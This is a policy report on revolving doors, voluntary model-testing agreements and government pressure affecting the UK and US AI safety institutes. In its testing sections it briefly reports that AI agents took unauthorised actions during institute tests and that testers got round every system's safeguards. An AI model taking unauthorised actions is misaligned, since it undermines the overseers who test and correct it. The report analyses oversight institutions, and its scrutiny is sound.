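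Neither result applies directly to the AI institutes. A patent examiner makes many yes-or-no decisions in their own name, usually with little supervision. AISI and CAISI examine far fewer models and do not approve or refuse them, so nobody could repeat the patent study there. The institutes also lack a good comparison group, because a model tester may see only a handful of companies as possible employers, and leniency towards all of them would be hard to tell apart from ordinary caution.

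The temptation is probably greater in AI, though. A patent examiner earning $75,000 to $104,000 could expect to start at up to $160,000 as a patent attorney. A researcher who leaves a public salary for a leading AI company can get a much larger raise. The bank study also found that the best-educated supervisors left soonest and that supervisors were staying for less time. Of those who started in 1988, 88% remained for at least three years, compared with 64% of those who started two decades later. An AI institute is likely to have the same trouble keeping its most able staff.

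The prospect of a company job may make some officials lenient and others strict, depending on the work they do. AI companies employ people to attack their own models before outsiders do, so a tester who finds a serious flaw in a company's safeguards gives it a good reason to hire them. A policy official probably has less to gain from being strict, because a company would mainly value their good relations with ministers and knowledge of how ministers make decisions.

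### What the rules restrict

The UK government's *Business Appointment Rules for Crown Servants* apply to every civil servant, including those on fixed-term contracts. The rules treat movement between government and other sectors as being in the public interest. They are meant to prevent officials from favouring a firm in the hope of a job, and former officials from exploiting their contacts or confidential information. They are also meant to stop a company from gaining an unfair advantage by hiring someone who knows about unannounced policy or its competitors' secrets.

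The restrictions depend on rank. Officials at director-general level and above need clearance for any job they take within two years of leaving, and normally may not lobby the government during that time. Permanent secretaries, who run departments, must also wait at least three months before starting a job, unless they get a waiver. Everyone else needs clearance only in certain circumstances, for instance if they had official dealings with the company in their last two years or saw its competitors' sensitive information. That requirement lasts two years for the senior civil service and usually one year for those below it. The government can impose a waiting period of up to two years on any of these officials.

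Under these criteria, an AISI tester who moved to a developer would usually have to apply, because they would have dealt with its staff or tested its rivals' models. Cabinet Office guidance of the same title warns that conditions or a delay cannot always remove the risk from commercially sensitive information, and that the person may then need to turn down the job. But the guidance also treats a return to a former profession as a mitigating factor. A researcher who came from an AI company, spent two years at AISI and went back might therefore face fewer restrictions than a career civil servant who took the same job, although the researcher's return is closer to what people usually mean by a revolving door.

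The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA) advised on the most senior cases until the government closed it on 13 October 2025 (ACOBA, 2025). The Civil Service Commission took over cases at director-general level and above, and Sir Laurie Magnus, the Adviser on Ministerial Standards, took over those of former ministers (Civil Service Commission, *Advising on exits*, 2025). Departments still handle the vast majority of applications themselves. Markson (2026), in *Civil Service Commission launches review of revolving-doors rules*, reported that the Commission had begun its first audits of how 20 departments do this. It had also begun to review the rules for the most senior officials and expected to finish the review in the autumn.

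The British guidance does not provide for fines. The main sanction for a breach is public embarrassment, because the Commission publishes the details on its website and in its annual report.

American law restricts less but has much tougher penalties. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Post-Employment, “Revolving Door,” Laws* (2012), it mostly limits what former officials may do for a new employer, such as lobbying. It does not generally stop them from taking the job, although narrower rules apply to bank examiners and procurement officials. The main provision is section 207 of Title 18, the U.S. Code's *Restrictions on former officers, employees, and elected officials*, which sets several bans:

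- A former official may never try to influence the government on an employer's behalf over a matter that involved specific parties and in which the official took a personal and substantial part.
- For two years, the same applies to such matters that were pending under the official's responsibility in the last year of service, even if the official did no work on them.
- For one year, a senior official may not approach the old department for an employer on any matter in which the employer wants official action. A two-year version covers the very highest ranks.

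An agreement between CAISI and Anthropic, or a CAISI test of an Anthropic model, would probably count as a matter involving specific parties, but a testing standard for the whole industry probably would not. The director of the Office of Government Ethics can waive the one-year ban for many senior posts if the ban makes it too hard to recruit qualified people and the waiver wouldn't create undue influence. CAISI could make a reasonable case for such a waiver.

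*Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023) gives the penalties for breaking section 207 as up to a year in prison, or up to five years if the violation is wilful. A court may also impose a civil penalty of up to $50,000 or the amount the person earned from the violation, whichever is greater. But the one-year ban leaves a large gap, because a former official can still advise new colleagues behind the scenes on how to approach the old agency.

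The same study, by Kalmenovitz and colleagues, found signs that these bans influence officials while they are still in government. The one-year ban generally applies above a salary threshold, which was $172,400 in 2021. In payroll records for 22 million federal employees, salaries clustered just below the threshold in 33 agencies, as though staff were forgoing raises to stay exempt from the ban. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, was exempt until 2013. Once the ban applied there, lawyers paid above the threshold became more active in enforcement, which suggests that the prospect of industry jobs had been making them lenient.

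Article 16 of the EU's Staff Regulations requires former officials to tell their institution about any job they plan to take within two years of leaving. If the job relates to their last three years of work and could conflict with the institution's legitimate interests, the institution may forbid it or attach conditions. For 12 months after leaving, senior officials normally may not lobby their former colleagues on matters they handled. Anyone who breaks these rules risks disciplinary action. The Commission can therefore block a job, which section 207 does not allow.

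This power could matter a good deal for the AI Office, whose staff can now open cases against the companies that might hire them. The departures Transformer reported in 2025 were to AISI, so they do not show how many of the Office's staff have gone to companies.

### The British department's records

DSIT published the conditions it set for some of its senior staff when they took outside jobs. Three of the six people listed for 2025 went to AI companies, two to Anthropic and one to Nscale, a British firm that builds data centres for AI. Anthropic signed a $45 billion deal for Nscale's computing power in August 2026.

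| Official | Post in DSIT | New job | Start | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daisy McGregor | Deputy director, AI international policy | External affairs, Anthropic | 18 days after leaving | Immediate recusal from live policy discussions; no engagement with the government for three months; no lobbying for Anthropic's particular benefit for a year |
| Imran Shafi | Director, AI opportunities and AI policy | Chief strategy officer, Nscale | Date still to be confirmed | Immediate recusal from live policy discussions; no lobbying for a year |
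| James Lowe | Head of AI engineering | Member of technical staff, Anthropic | The day after leaving | None beyond those that applied to all three |

All three also had to keep privileged information to themselves and, while still in government, stay out of commercial discussions that could involve their future employer. For two years they had to check the rules before taking any other job. DSIT did not make any of them wait before starting their new jobs. McGregor's three months without government contact began after she left the department, and she spent most of them at Anthropic.

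McGregor's case also shows how much contact with government a lobbying ban can still allow. In February 2025, the month she left, the government signed a non-binding memorandum of understanding with Anthropic that included plans for research with AISI on the capabilities and security risks of AI models. DSIT's conditions expressly allowed her to work on "all aspects" of this memorandum for Anthropic, and to build and maintain relationships with the government.

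The exemption is understandable, since the government wanted the partnership to work and McGregor understood both sides. It also let a company send a recent AI policy official to talk to the government about AI. Under Cabinet Office guidance, as updated eight months after she left, former officials should not take jobs that involve in-house lobbying unless the employer clearly separates them from the lobbying.

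DSIT was stricter with some people who went elsewhere. When its deputy director of strategic engagement joined One Small Thing, a charity, the department barred her from lobbying for two years, twice as long as it barred McGregor or Shafi. There may have been good reasons for the difference, but they aren't in the published summaries.

DSIT (2026) listed four people for January to March 2026, none of whom joined an AI company. The closest case was Liam Wilkinson, the head of AI incubation, who became an engineer at the Tony Blair Institute, subject to a one-year ban on lobbying.

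No job title in either year shows that its holder worked at AISI. This is only weak evidence that AISI staff don't join AI companies, because the records would miss most of those who did. Departments publish cases only for the lower two grades of the senior civil service, and the Civil Service Commission publishes those for the grades above. Many AISI researchers and engineers probably rank below the senior civil service, so one of them could join OpenAI, with or without conditions, and never appear in a public record. The records also omit people who didn't need to apply, who took a company job after their one- or two-year application period had ended, or who advised the government without being civil servants.

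Nobody can calculate a departure rate from these records without also knowing how many people left each year, where they all went and how many stayed. The records include only senior people whose new jobs needed permission, and a job at an AI company is the kind that would need it for someone who worked on AI policy. Three out of six therefore doesn't mean that half of DSIT's leavers went to AI companies.

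### Departures from the institutes

Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US institute, went on to work for Anthropic. She ran the institute for about a year and left in February 2025, a few weeks after Donald Trump took office. Insurance Journal reported that she had overseen the institute's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, which let it test their models before release. Concordia's profile of her lists her as Anthropic's head of beneficial deployments.

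That title suggests a job with little connection to government testing. Section 207 would not have stopped her from taking it, but it would probably bar her permanently from lobbying the government about the Anthropic agreement she had overseen.

Kelly reached an agreement with Anthropic and then went to work there, which looks bad. But the institute also reached an agreement with OpenAI, and the change of president gives an obvious reason for her departure. Neither source suggests that she discussed a job with Anthropic while in office. Showing capture would require evidence that the institute treated Anthropic better than OpenAI while she ran it, or that it was too lenient with both.

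Nitarshan Rajkumar, a policy adviser who helped to create AISI, left the British civil service in August 2024. UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* quotes his farewell post, in which he said he would keep working on "advancing global progress in AI" but named no employer, so the post does not show whether he joined an AI company. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, left to found a non-profit.

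### Rishi Sunak

Sunak founded AISI as prime minister but never worked there. In 2025 he asked ACOBA for advice on becoming a paid, part-time senior adviser to Anthropic. His application fell under the *Business Appointment Rules for Ministers*, which generally bar former ministers from lobbying the UK government for two years.

ACOBA's letter of advice, *Business Appointment Application* (2025), first considers whether Sunak's job at Anthropic could be a reward for something he did in office, and the committee thought it was not. Sunak had met Anthropic once, at a round table with other companies in May 2023, and the Cabinet Office knew of no decision he had made that was specific to the company. He said Anthropic approached him after he stepped down as leader of the opposition.

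The committee was more worried about the access and information Sunak could give Anthropic. The company had a significant interest in UK policy, and governments were debating how to regulate AI, so people could reasonably suspect it of buying access. Sunak might still hold useful confidential information, although much of it was out of date after 14 months and a change of government.

ACOBA set conditions for two years from the day Sunak left office. He could not lobby the government for Anthropic, initiate contact with the government on the company's behalf, or advise on government bids and contracts. He had to limit his advice to strategy, economics and geopolitics, and avoid subjects that would conflict with his time as prime minister. Anthropic agreed to these terms in writing. Sunak said he would give his pay to a charity he and his wife had set up.

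The committee was stricter with Sunak than DSIT had been with McGregor earlier that year. It thought any contact he initiated for Anthropic would look like lobbying, whereas DSIT allowed her to maintain relationships with the government after three months. One reason for the difference is that a former prime minister has far more influence than a deputy director. But McGregor had left government weeks before joining Anthropic, so her knowledge of AI policy was much more up to date than his.

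Sunak's two-year conditions ran from when he left office in July 2024, so they ended in July 2026, only about ten months after ACOBA's letter. The ban on using privileged information has no end date, and a separate parliamentary rule forbids him to lobby for pay while he is an MP.

Bicer (2026) reports that Sunak has also taken an advisory role at Microsoft, and that George Osborne, a former chancellor, has joined OpenAI. Politicians like these could influence AISI only indirectly, through the ministers who set its budget and mission. Sunak's influence on ministers is probably limited, since his party is in opposition. Nothing in ACOBA's account suggests that he shaped the institute to suit a future employer.

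### Matt Clifford

Clifford, a technology investor, was Sunak's representative for the Bletchley Park summit and helped to build the task force that became AISI. He later wrote the AI Opportunities Action Plan. He also chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on high-risk science. In September 2026 he joined Anthropic as managing director of international affairs, responsible for its dealings with governments outside North America. He planned to remain chair of ARIA.

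Matt Clifford's plan to remain chair of ARIA while working as an Anthropic executive lasted five days, according to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*. Anthropic is one of ARIA's suppliers, because ARIA pays for a licence to use its technology. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade had reviewed the arrangement and accepted that Clifford would stand aside from any ARIA business that might pose a conflict. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, still called it a clear conflict of interest and wrote to the AI minister.

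The Guardian reported that pressure from senior MPs had forced Clifford out. He said he had decided to go so that his new job would not distract from ARIA's work. The Secretary of State asked him to stay until 6 November while the government looked for a successor, and he agreed, with safeguards against conflicts of interest. The campaigner Tom Darling, in openDemocracy's *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK’s Sovereign AI*, says the period is six months.

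Darling argues that British start-ups will now compete for public contracts against a lobbyist who knows all the politicians and officials who matter, and who gained that access as the start-ups' champion. He wants a legally required cooling-off period before such moves. Tom Brake, who runs the campaign group Unlock Democracy, told the Guardian that an adviser who takes detailed knowledge of AI policy to a company could weaken the government's position if it later wants to argue for caution.

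The Next Web found no evidence that Clifford had done anything improper, and both ARIA and Anthropic say he had no part in the commercial discussions between them. His resignation will remove the conflict at ARIA, but he will still represent Anthropic to a government whose AI institute he helped to create. The safeguards The Next Web describes apply only to his work for ARIA. Onwurah has asked the government for its conflict-of-interest assessments, which may show whether it also considered Clifford's contacts with AISI.

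## Voluntary testing agreements and the power to withhold a model

Neither AISI nor CAISI can require developers to provide models, which gives a developer more direct influence over them than a friend on their staff would. A developer that dislikes one report can withhold its next model, and the institute's staff know this when they write the report.

### How a test comes about

In pre-deployment testing, an outside body examines a model before the developer releases it. Official statements and press reports suggest that a test has roughly five stages.

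1. The developer offers a model. Outsiders often don't know what a company has built or when it plans to release it. The first American agreements, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, cover "major new models", a term the announcement does not define. A developer could avoid a test by treating a model as a minor update, or delay one by offering the model late.

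2. The two sides agree terms, including which version of the model the institute will get. Developers add safeguards, meaning training and filters that make a model refuse dangerous requests. A tester who has only the public version may learn how well the model refuses, but not everything it could do if someone got round the refusals. Developers "frequently" give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind*, which implies that they sometimes don't.

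3. The institute runs its tests. One of AISI's is a simulated attack on a company's computer network, which takes 32 steps. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Because results vary like this, testers need time for repeated runs. A developer that hands over a model a few days before launch gives them very little.

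4. The developer sees the results. In 2024 the US institute planned to give OpenAI and Anthropic feedback on possible safety improvements, in collaboration with AISI. The developer can then repair a fault, postpone the launch or release the model unchanged.

5. The institute may publish a report, and the developer may describe the tests in its system card. NIST's two announcements do not cover whether a developer can read a report in advance, ask for changes or block it.

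A developer can narrow the work at the second and third stages, but can stop it altogether only by refusing at the first. Companies now release new models every few months, so any test may also affect whether the institute gets access to the next model.

### The American agreements

On 29 August 2024 the US institute announced separate memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. Each set up a framework for access to models before and after release, and for joint research on measuring and reducing risks. Campus Technology's *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024) quotes Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, who welcomed the chance to test models rigorously "before widespread deployment". It also notes that California's legislators were about to vote on a bill to regulate AI. Companies that faced a state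 law may have wanted a voluntary federal arrangement to point to, but the timing alone doesn't establish that motive.

The Trump administration later renegotiated the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026, and said the earlier partnerships now reflected the commerce secretary's directives and America's AI Action Plan, the administration's AI strategy. A spokesperson told Axios that the two earlier arrangements were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs". MeriTalk also attributes the changes to the administration's priorities.

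The 2026 announcement describes a broader arrangement than the 2024 one. Tests can take place in classified environments, and evaluators from across government can take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security specialists that CAISI convenes. One stated aim is to give the government a clear understanding of international competition in AI, whereas the 2024 announcement concentrated on safety. NIST attributes the renegotiation to a change in government policy. The companies may also have won concessions, but outsiders can't check because neither announcement includes the text of an agreement.

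The missing details would show how much power the companies have. They include how early a developer must hand over a model, who chooses the tests, who controls the results and how either side can withdraw.

NIST does have standard terms for its AI consortium, which is a separate arrangement. Members sign a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), which American federal laboratories use for joint research with outside parties. NIST promised qualifying applicants a template in the notice that invited the first members (Federal Register, 2023). It has kept the CRADA requirement since renaming the group the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium and widening its aims to include investment and "economically beneficial adoption". Members can contribute expertise, products, data or models, so an organisation can join without giving NIST a model to examine.

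Federal law sets some of a CRADA's terms. Section 3710a of Title 15 of the U.S. Code protects the trade secrets that a partner shares and lets the laboratory keep commercially valuable results confidential for up to five years. The partner gets the option of an exclusive licence, within an agreed field, to inventions that laboratory staff make under the agreement, while the government keeps the right to use them. The section leaves termination and pre-publication review largely to the parties. These rules govern consortium membership, but they are not a guide to the terms of the testing agreements, because NIST describes the 2024 ones as memoranda of understanding.

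NIST has also published a standard agreement, the *ARIA Data Transfer Agreement Reference*, for ARIA, a programme that assesses AI systems submitted by outside organisations (unrelated to the British research agency of the same name). The agreement covers the transfer of software, access credentials and AI-generated data. CAISI's work on unreleased models probably requires more secrecy, but CAISI could publish a blank agreement without revealing any trade secrets.

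American companies also have more to lose by refusing their own government than by refusing AISI. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order for a voluntary process in which companies would share models with the government 30 days before wider release. *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them* reports that the order ruled out turning the process into a licensing regime. OpenAI's executives said later that month that no such process existed yet, but the administration was already asking the company to stagger a release. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

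OpenAI complied with a request it disliked, two weeks after the Commerce Department put export restrictions on Anthropic's models. In August the Trump administration met technology leaders to finalise a process for reviewing AI models before release. TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026) reports that the process would cover only models that their developers tightly control, and that it was not publicly known how the government would enforce it.

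### What is public about the British terms

Less is public about AISI's testing terms. A Bloomberg columnist, writing in Mint, reported that its staff work under "strict non-disclosure agreements", although they talk privately about their worries over new models. Such agreements ordinarily help keep valuable details of unreleased models from competitors and descriptions of their weaknesses from attackers. The column does not give the agreements' wording, but if they also cover dealings with the developer, a researcher who thought that AISI had softened a report to please a company could not say so publicly.

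In January 2026 an MP or peer noted that Google DeepMind had let AISI test Gemini 3 before release, and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records the answer from Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister. He declined to give "a running commentary" on which models AISI was testing or could access, citing commercial and security sensitivities, and said that AISI aimed to publish results where possible.

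The government has been more forthcoming when access went well. In April Narayan revealed that AISI had tested Mythos, which he called the most capable model it had evaluated for cyber attacks, according to City AM's *AI security officials test Anthropic cyber threat*. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a minister telling the House of Lords in June that AISI was among "only a handful of organisations" that had both Mythos and Fable before release. There may be good reasons to discuss one model and not another, but selective disclosure means the public learns about the access AISI gets and not about the companies that refuse it.

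### The 2024 dispute over promised access

In spring 2024, Politico reported that most of the leading AI companies had not let the UK AISI test their models before release. OpenAI and Meta were about to launch new models, and four people close to the matter said neither had given the institute access. Anthropic had released its latest models in March without such testing. Anthropic's Jack Clark called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, complained about companies having to jump through hoops in every jurisdiction, and said Meta's main relationship was with the US institute.

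It is unclear whether the companies had made the promise that critics accused them of breaking. ПульсХаб's *Внутри смелого эксперимента Великобритании в области безопасности искусственного интеллекта* (2025), a Russian-language account of AISI's origins, reports that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic agreed at a 2023 meeting with Sunak to give the British government early access to their newest models. Some people in AI policy, reportedly including AISI staff, also believed that the companies had committed to this.

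The published evidence is weaker. The testing plan from the Bletchley Park summit does not appear to commit any named company to submitting future models, and Sunak's public statement about access was ambiguous. The summit was his project, so he had a reason to present a loose understanding as a firm commitment. The companies seem to have done little to correct that impression.

The three executives' promise may well have been too vague to break. "Early access" could mean a month with the safeguards removed or an afternoon with the finished product. A written agreement would have settled which was meant, and a published one would have let outsiders judge who was right.

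Politico's account may also have been incomplete, because companies and governments keep tests of unreleased models secret. AISI's access improved without a law, and by January 2025 it had tested 16 models, some of them before release, including models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. But according to ПульсХаб, the institute rarely published its results or indicated whether the companies had acted on them.

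### Mythos 5.1

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners in Project Glasswing, an industry group it had formed around the original Mythos. AISI had not tested the new model. According to TNW's summary, the Financial Times called this the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch. That claim is hard to reconcile with Politico's 2024 report, although it may be true of the period since regular testing began.

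AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the lack of access in a letter to a parliamentary committee, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. Anthropic said the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations", so the company apparently did not single out AISI among foreign bodies.

Anthropic has not explained the decision publicly. According to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, some British officials suspected that the company was following a request from Washington, but nobody had confirmed this when the Financial Times published its report. Anthropic had said that it was coordinating with the US government to extend access, at home and abroad, as quickly as possible. This suggests that US officials had some say over who received the model, but it doesn't show that they told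 Anthropic to leave AISI out.

TNW's August report *The White House is now deciding who gets access* makes government involvement more plausible. It relays CNBC's finding that Glasswing's partner list now needed the administration's approval. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed. If those sources were right, Anthropic may not have been free to add a foreign testing body on its own.

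None of these reports suggests that Anthropic was retaliating against AISI for its findings in August. The institute's testers had caught agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) from both OpenAI and Anthropic taking unauthorised actions in the laboratory that month. OpenAI had just as much reason to be annoyed, but it let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before the model's release in September.

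The British government was much calmer in public than in private. Minval Politika quotes a government source who said national security officials feared a trend of AISI losing access to the newest models. The Cabinet Office had already ordered an urgent assessment of what that would mean. But when an opposition leader raised the report in Parliament, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, replied only that AI posed risks to national security and could also provide solutions, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. A government spokesperson told IT Pro that AISI still collaborated closely with its partners, "including Anthropic" (*Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*).

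Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons Business and Trade Committee, wrote to ask for a reply by 15 September because the matter was urgent.

Ministers may have been mild because the government needed the company's models and did not want to criticise it, or because they believed Washington was responsible and preferred to negotiate quietly. Either way, their mildness is evidence only about ministers, and AISI's testers could still have been as frank as before.

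### The White House request

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from AISI until the US had reviewed them. It cited a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and its stated aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

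The request is therefore better established than the reason for withholding Mythos 5.1. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* reports that the American request led Anthropic to stop British officials from reviewing the model. This may be right, since the administration official said the policy applied to "every new frontier model", which would include Mythos 5.1. AISI's earlier test of Astra doesn't rule out this explanation, because OpenAI could have gone through an American review first. But the press learned of the request more than three weeks after Mythos 5.1 came out, and these reports don't give the date the White House made it.

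The request probably affected other models too. On 22 September Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI had released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (Ross Kelly, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, 2026). AISI could presumably study the public versions afterwards, but by then it was too late to find a flaw before customers did.

None of these reports mentions a legal order, so OpenAI and Anthropic could in principle have refused when the government pressed them to withhold models. But they were dealing with an administration that had cut off foreign users of Anthropic's models three months earlier.

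On present evidence, this was influence by a government, not capture by the companies. None of these reports suggests that OpenAI or Anthropic, the two companies named in the request, asked for it. An industry motive is also possible, since Clegg had complained in 2024 about testing in several countries, and a system in which American officials test first would suit a company that shared his view. But Clegg spoke for Meta, which the request did not name.

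Britain regained access in October. The Telegraph reported on the 11th that the administration had reversed its request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Neither Trump's representatives nor the two companies immediately responded to Reuters. The next day Narayan announced that Britain would be able to test the most powerful models before release. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that the Telegraph credited his lobbying, while he credited a recent summit with King Charles III where ministers had talked to technology executives.

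*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the interruption at 17 days. That is the time between the two newspaper reports, so AISI may have lacked access for longer, especially if the same request kept it from testing Mythos 5.1. When Bloomberg asked Narayan whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country reliant on "someone else's technology" had to be realistic about permanence.

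### Does dependence make an institute cautious?

Dependence on companies can influence an institute even if they never threaten it. De Zoete told the parliamentary committee that AISI's "trusted relationships" allowed it to test models that represented big jumps in capability. A director who relies on that trust has a reason not to offend the companies. Companies can also take their models to other evaluators. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has recommended METR, a Californian research organisation, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri see growing competition from other public bodies and American non-profits. If developers can choose their evaluators, each evaluator has some reason to be agreeable.

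AISI still seems willing to publish findings that developers may not welcome. In April it reported that Mythos was the first model to complete its simulated network attack. *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos* (Farrell, 2026) reports that the government wrote an open letter to business leaders about the increased risk two days later. AISI's first trends report found that testers could still get round the protections of every system they examined, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's summary, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. AISI also published its findings about unauthorised behaviour by Mythos 5, even though it had good reason to want access to Anthropic's next model.

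AISI could hide caution towards developers more easily in its unpublished work. It might drop a test that a developer disliked, or accept an unconvincing explanation for a fault. The non-disclosure agreements and the government's refusal to list the models make it hard for outsiders to find out whether this happens.

Voluntary testing also gave governments access to models before any of the three bodies had the power to demand it. AISI examined unreleased models for more than two years before the EU AI Office's enforcement powers began in August 2026. AISI tested the original Mythos before its release. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, which is separate from the AI Office, started testing Mythos 5 in September after months of talks. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent", partly because he thinks AISI has more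 overall capacity than CAISI. If he is right, the public loses more when AISI doesn't test a model than it would if CAISI didn't.

So far, the evidence supports the second reading better than the first. Companies have withheld models, and AISI has missed tests as a result, but no public evidence shows that it softened a finding to regain access to a model. This could change if access becomes less certain. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, argues that an institute that relies on companies to volunteer their models "has no teeth", and he wants governments to make independent testing mandatory. A British law could bind the companies, but it would be much less useful if the US government forbade them to comply.

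Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute expects Washington to become more protective because it increasingly treats the American lead in AI as a security asset. He called any British strategy that relies on AISI beyond the next two years "unserious". Burnham's government has kept to voluntary cooperation for now. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* reports that in late November he asked the companies to be transparent and offered AISI's help evaluating their models.

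## Contracts, partnerships and research money

The British government wants AI companies to give it early access to their models, build tools for public services, invest in infrastructure and help pay for research. DSIT, AISI's parent department, has pursued all of these aims, often with the same company and sometimes in the same document.

### A customer that also tests

Governments often buy from companies whose products they check. For example, a health service buys medicines that another public agency has to approve. This mostly works because the agency has legal powers and does not answer to the buyers. AISI has no such powers, and it belongs to the department that negotiates with the companies.

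If AISI found a serious flaw in a model a month before ministers were due to launch a public service built on it, a government that only tested models would want to warn people. But even if the company asked for nothing, the government might prefer a quiet repair because it is the company's customer, and it would want to avoid alarming headlines because it promotes AI.

When OpenAI signed an agreement with DSIT in 2025, Engadget's *OpenAI is getting closer with the UK government* argued that if officials come to depend on a company's tools, they will be more inclined to favour that company when they make policy. It also pointed out that the agreement left the government free to buy from Anthropic instead.

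An ordinary purchase doesn't create much dependence. Some terms, though, tilt a contract towards the supplier:

- **No competition.** In a direct award, a department picks a supplier without inviting rival bids. Officials then have no competing offers with which to compare the price, and those who chose the supplier may be reluctant to admit that it was a poor choice.
- **Exclusivity.** If a department agrees to use only one company's models, it loses the option of giving the work to a competitor.
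- **Secrecy.** Outsiders can't judge a bargain whose terms they can't read.
- **Control of results.** A supplier that can edit, delay or veto a report can keep bad news from the public.
- **Lock-in.** Staff learn one product and build their software around it, so switching becomes expensive. The supplier can then raise its price, and the government has more to lose from a quarrel.

Control of results matters most for AISI because it would directly affect the institute's findings. The other terms would affect the institute mainly through ministers, who might then pressure it.

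### The three memoranda

DSIT signed memoranda of understanding with three leading developers in 2025. The first was with Anthropic (UK government, *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities*, 2025). *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (Meyer, 2025) reported it together with AISI's change of name the same week. DSIT signed with OpenAI in July (UK government, *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities*, 2025) and with Google DeepMind in December (UK government, *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities*, 2025).

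| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 14 February 2025 | 21 July 2025 | 11 December 2025 |
| Public services | Explore AI tools that help people find government information and services online | Look for uses across government, possibly including justice, defence and education | Explore a "Gemini for Government" offer, and develop a version of Gemini based on England's national curriculum |
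| Science and the economy | Explore work on start-ups, supply chains and scientific research; draw on Anthropic's data on how people use AI | Explore a part for OpenAI in AI Growth Zones and research infrastructure | Support automated laboratories; give British scientists priority access to DeepMind's scientific models |
| AISI | Continue existing research on capabilities and security risks | "May include" a new information-sharing programme and joint safety research | Exchange technical information, do joint research and give AISI "priority technical access" to frontier models |
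| Legally binding? | No | No | No |
| Duration | Not specified | Not specified | 36 months |

None of the memoranda commits the government to buy anything or to use one company exclusively, so none could lock it in to a single supplier. They commit the companies to little as well. Only DeepMind's mentions access to models for AISI, and it does not define "priority". Anthropic agreed only to continue its research with the institute, so it could withhold Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without breaking its memorandum.

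All three memoranda also leave any binding agreements between the two sides unaffected. If DSIT or AISI has accepted binding terms on testing, confidentiality or publication, those terms are in other documents.

The procurement provisions became more careful during the year. The Anthropic and OpenAI texts each have one awkward sentence saying that the memorandum "does not prejudice against future procurement decisions". Under the much clearer DeepMind text, signing gives Google no advantage or disadvantage in any competition, and neither side intends to do anything that could create a conflict of interest in a later procurement.

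That wording rules out open favouritism, but a company can still gain an informal advantage. DeepMind may lend engineering expertise to government departments and to DSIT's Incubator for AI. Engineers who have spent months with a department know what it needs long before it writes a tender. Rival suppliers would have to guess, unless the department gave them the same information.

The memoranda give the companies a channel to AISI's parent department, and they cover both security research and the promotion of AI. In the Anthropic memorandum, the two sides will work to reduce risks "to enable the significant AI opportunities". An institute guided by this phrase might treat a finding that slowed adoption as a failure. But ministers had openly chosen to promote AI, and the memoranda don't show that the companies persuaded them to.

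AISI has since published weaknesses in models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, which also counts against the suspicion that the agreements softened its work.

### AISI's own agreement with Google DeepMind

AISI and DeepMind announced a separate memorandum on research as part of the December partnership. According to AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*, the memorandum covers shared access to data and ideas, joint publications and dedicated work between the two teams. In a post on DeepMind's website, *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, Isaac and Larter (2025) add that the company will share access to its proprietary models.

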